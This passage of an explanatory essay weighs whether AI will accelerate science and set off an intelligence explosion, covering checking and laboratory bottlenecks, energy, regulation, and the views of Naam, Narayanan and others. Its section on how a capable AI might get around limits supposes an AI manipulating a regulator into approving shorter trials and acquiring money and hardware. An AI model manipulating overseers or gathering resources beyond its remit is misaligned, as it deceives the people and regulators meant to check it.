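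Checking the AI's work uses up part of the time the AI saves. Codreanu told the same reporter that, of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

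The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. The survey also records what scientists think is happening rather than how many discoveries they make. Still, we would expect a growing backlog when AI speeds up producing ideas much more than testing them. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) quotes Codreanu as saying that tasks AI "may not yet be very good at" still hold discovery back.

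Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much of researchers' work AI could take over, using about 207,000 research sessions, a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. The estimates range from 27% to 52% of the hours researchers spend on a project, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. If those hours disappeared and nothing else changed, the median project would go about 1.6 times as fast.

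The model's estimates for current AI are higher in the most computational fields, at 2.02 times the present output in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives a maximum of 15 to 16 times if AI took over every step that isn't physical. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold limit implies that physical work takes up about 6% of the time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that biology and chemistry would gain less because they depend more on laboratory work. The economists call these figures scenarios rather than forecasts.

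Even 16 times as much output from statistics and computer science would be a historic change, though it would reach most of the world through fields with much tighter limits. AI research is one of the fast fields because its experiments run on computers, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly AI would change medicine or manufacturing. In the OpenAI study, 98% of surveyed scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they would finish research tasks faster. But finishing those tasks faster may not speed up discovery if another step is the bottleneck.

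### Factories, energy and consent

After AI designs a useful new product, somebody still has to manufacture it on a large scale. Factories need machines, which come from other factories, and all of them need energy. Suppose AI uses 1% of the world's electricity and its consumption grows 2.5-fold a year. After five years it would need nearly all the electricity the world produces today. More efficient chips would postpone that point, but rapid growth in AI could eventually require a rapid increase in the number of power stations.

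Regulation and medical testing also add delays. If doctors need to know whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, faster analysis can't give them five years of results in a week. An AI might find an early sign that predicts survival, but someone would have to establish that the sign was reliable.

People and organisations also take time to adopt what already works. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* warns that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life. Companies would have to reorganise their work, governments to develop expertise, and workers to decide when to trust the systems.

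In a Substack note from September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses software engineering as a precedent for AI research. Many software teams now have AI write practically all their code, and they release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have benefited. He expects something similar in AI research, because people will still do the work that connects one task to the next, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI. He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if everybody gets ideas from the same few models.

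The precedent comes from AI that still needs people between tasks, so it provides little evidence about AI that doesn't. Narayanan allows that the two cases may differ. He thinks the human bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that regulating a fully closed improvement loop is more important than regulating superintelligence.

Some of the most dangerous uses of AI would also skip the slowest steps. A hospital needs a regulator's approval and its patients' consent before it uses a new treatment, but somebody who attacks computer systems needs neither. The harms of faster AI research could therefore arrive well before most of the benefits. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a white paper by Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers. In one of the white paper's scenarios, a year's worth of AI progress takes only weeks, which would leave governments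 almost no time to react. The researchers add that such an explosion is far from certain, since limited computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it.

### How a capable AI might get around the limits

The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would work on whatever was holding it back. It could start by choosing better experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one in ten is right. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from 10 to 40 a month, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month, and 30 hypotheses go untested. If the AI can also pick the ten most promising, and three of those are right, discoveries triple with no extra tests. But only about four of the 40 are right, so even perfect choices would bring only about four discoveries a month. Getting beyond that would take better hypotheses, and getting beyond ten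 would also take more tests.

Robots could do some of the experiments. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated research systems, told Peter Hall that today's automated laboratories are still fairly limited, mostly to some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be extremely expensive. More capable AI would probably improve the robots, but it would first have to build and test the new versions.

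An AI could also ask people for help. It might persuade a regulator that a shorter trial was safe, through good evidence or manipulation, or convince investors to pay for a power station. It could also earn money and buy what it needed. Yudkowsky describes a fast-thinking AI that orders proteins by email, and J. Storrs Hall describes an AI that works as an accountant to pay for new hardware.

All of these are plausible, and together they might make the weak links much less limiting. But they also end the AI's isolation. Experiments give it new data from outside, and robots give it more hardware. Persuasion works only if people do what the AI wants, and trade depends on what the rest of the economy can supply. An isolated AI could use its stored knowledge to plan good experiments, but it could not find out which of them worked.

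### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that AI research will explode in the first place. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he calculates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the reasons to doubt that faster AI research would amount to a singularity. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Diminishing returns mean that each gain in AI's abilities speeds up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress takes exponentially more money and computing power. In September, Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. In a second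 essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubts that running very large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

Later evidence has weakened the first essay's last point more than its others. Within six weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also discusses, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress takes more resources. They think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would make an explosion less likely.

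Naam's figure is much more pessimistic than the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which implies that the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two. These two careful attempts at the same problem differ by a factor of three to six, mostly because nobody outside the companies has good data on how much improvements in AI speed up research. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

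Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues the opposite. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check many of the results and AI can practise on thousands of problems, so AI should improve at research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI does research unaided, and their results suggest that this hasn't happened yet.

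Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has. In his introduction to the first essay, Smith goes further, predicting that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion. If so, a steady rise over 15 years could change the world as much as a sudden one, while giving people far longer to adapt.

### Has the singularity already begun?

Some of the best-known people in AI said in 2026 that the singularity has begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, according to Axios. Elon Musk has made the same claim since January, arguing that AI is already superhuman at many things. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, spoke more cautiously of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential".

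Altman, Musk and Hassabis don't all mean the same thing by "singularity". Altman had already written in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started. He described a gradual process in which astonishing things soon become routine, so people living through it may not notice a break. Musk bases his claim on what AI can do now. Hassabis's "foothills" metaphor implies that the singularity is close but still in the future. Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 is also about the future, but it concerns AI development rather than human history.

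Axios describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition it has certainly begun, arguably in 2016, when researchers were already using AI to find better training algorithms. Vinge's definition requires a greater-than-human intelligence that sets off runaway progress. Being superhuman at many things isn't enough, since chess computers have been superhuman at chess for decades. Today's models are superhuman at far more, but people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the data centres.

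Von Neumann's version, at least as Ulam remembered it, is even further off. AI has transformed mathematics in a year and may well do the same to other fields, but most people's work, families and governments would still be recognisable to someone from 2020. Altman and Musk also run companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress. Vinge expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030, so he could still be right.
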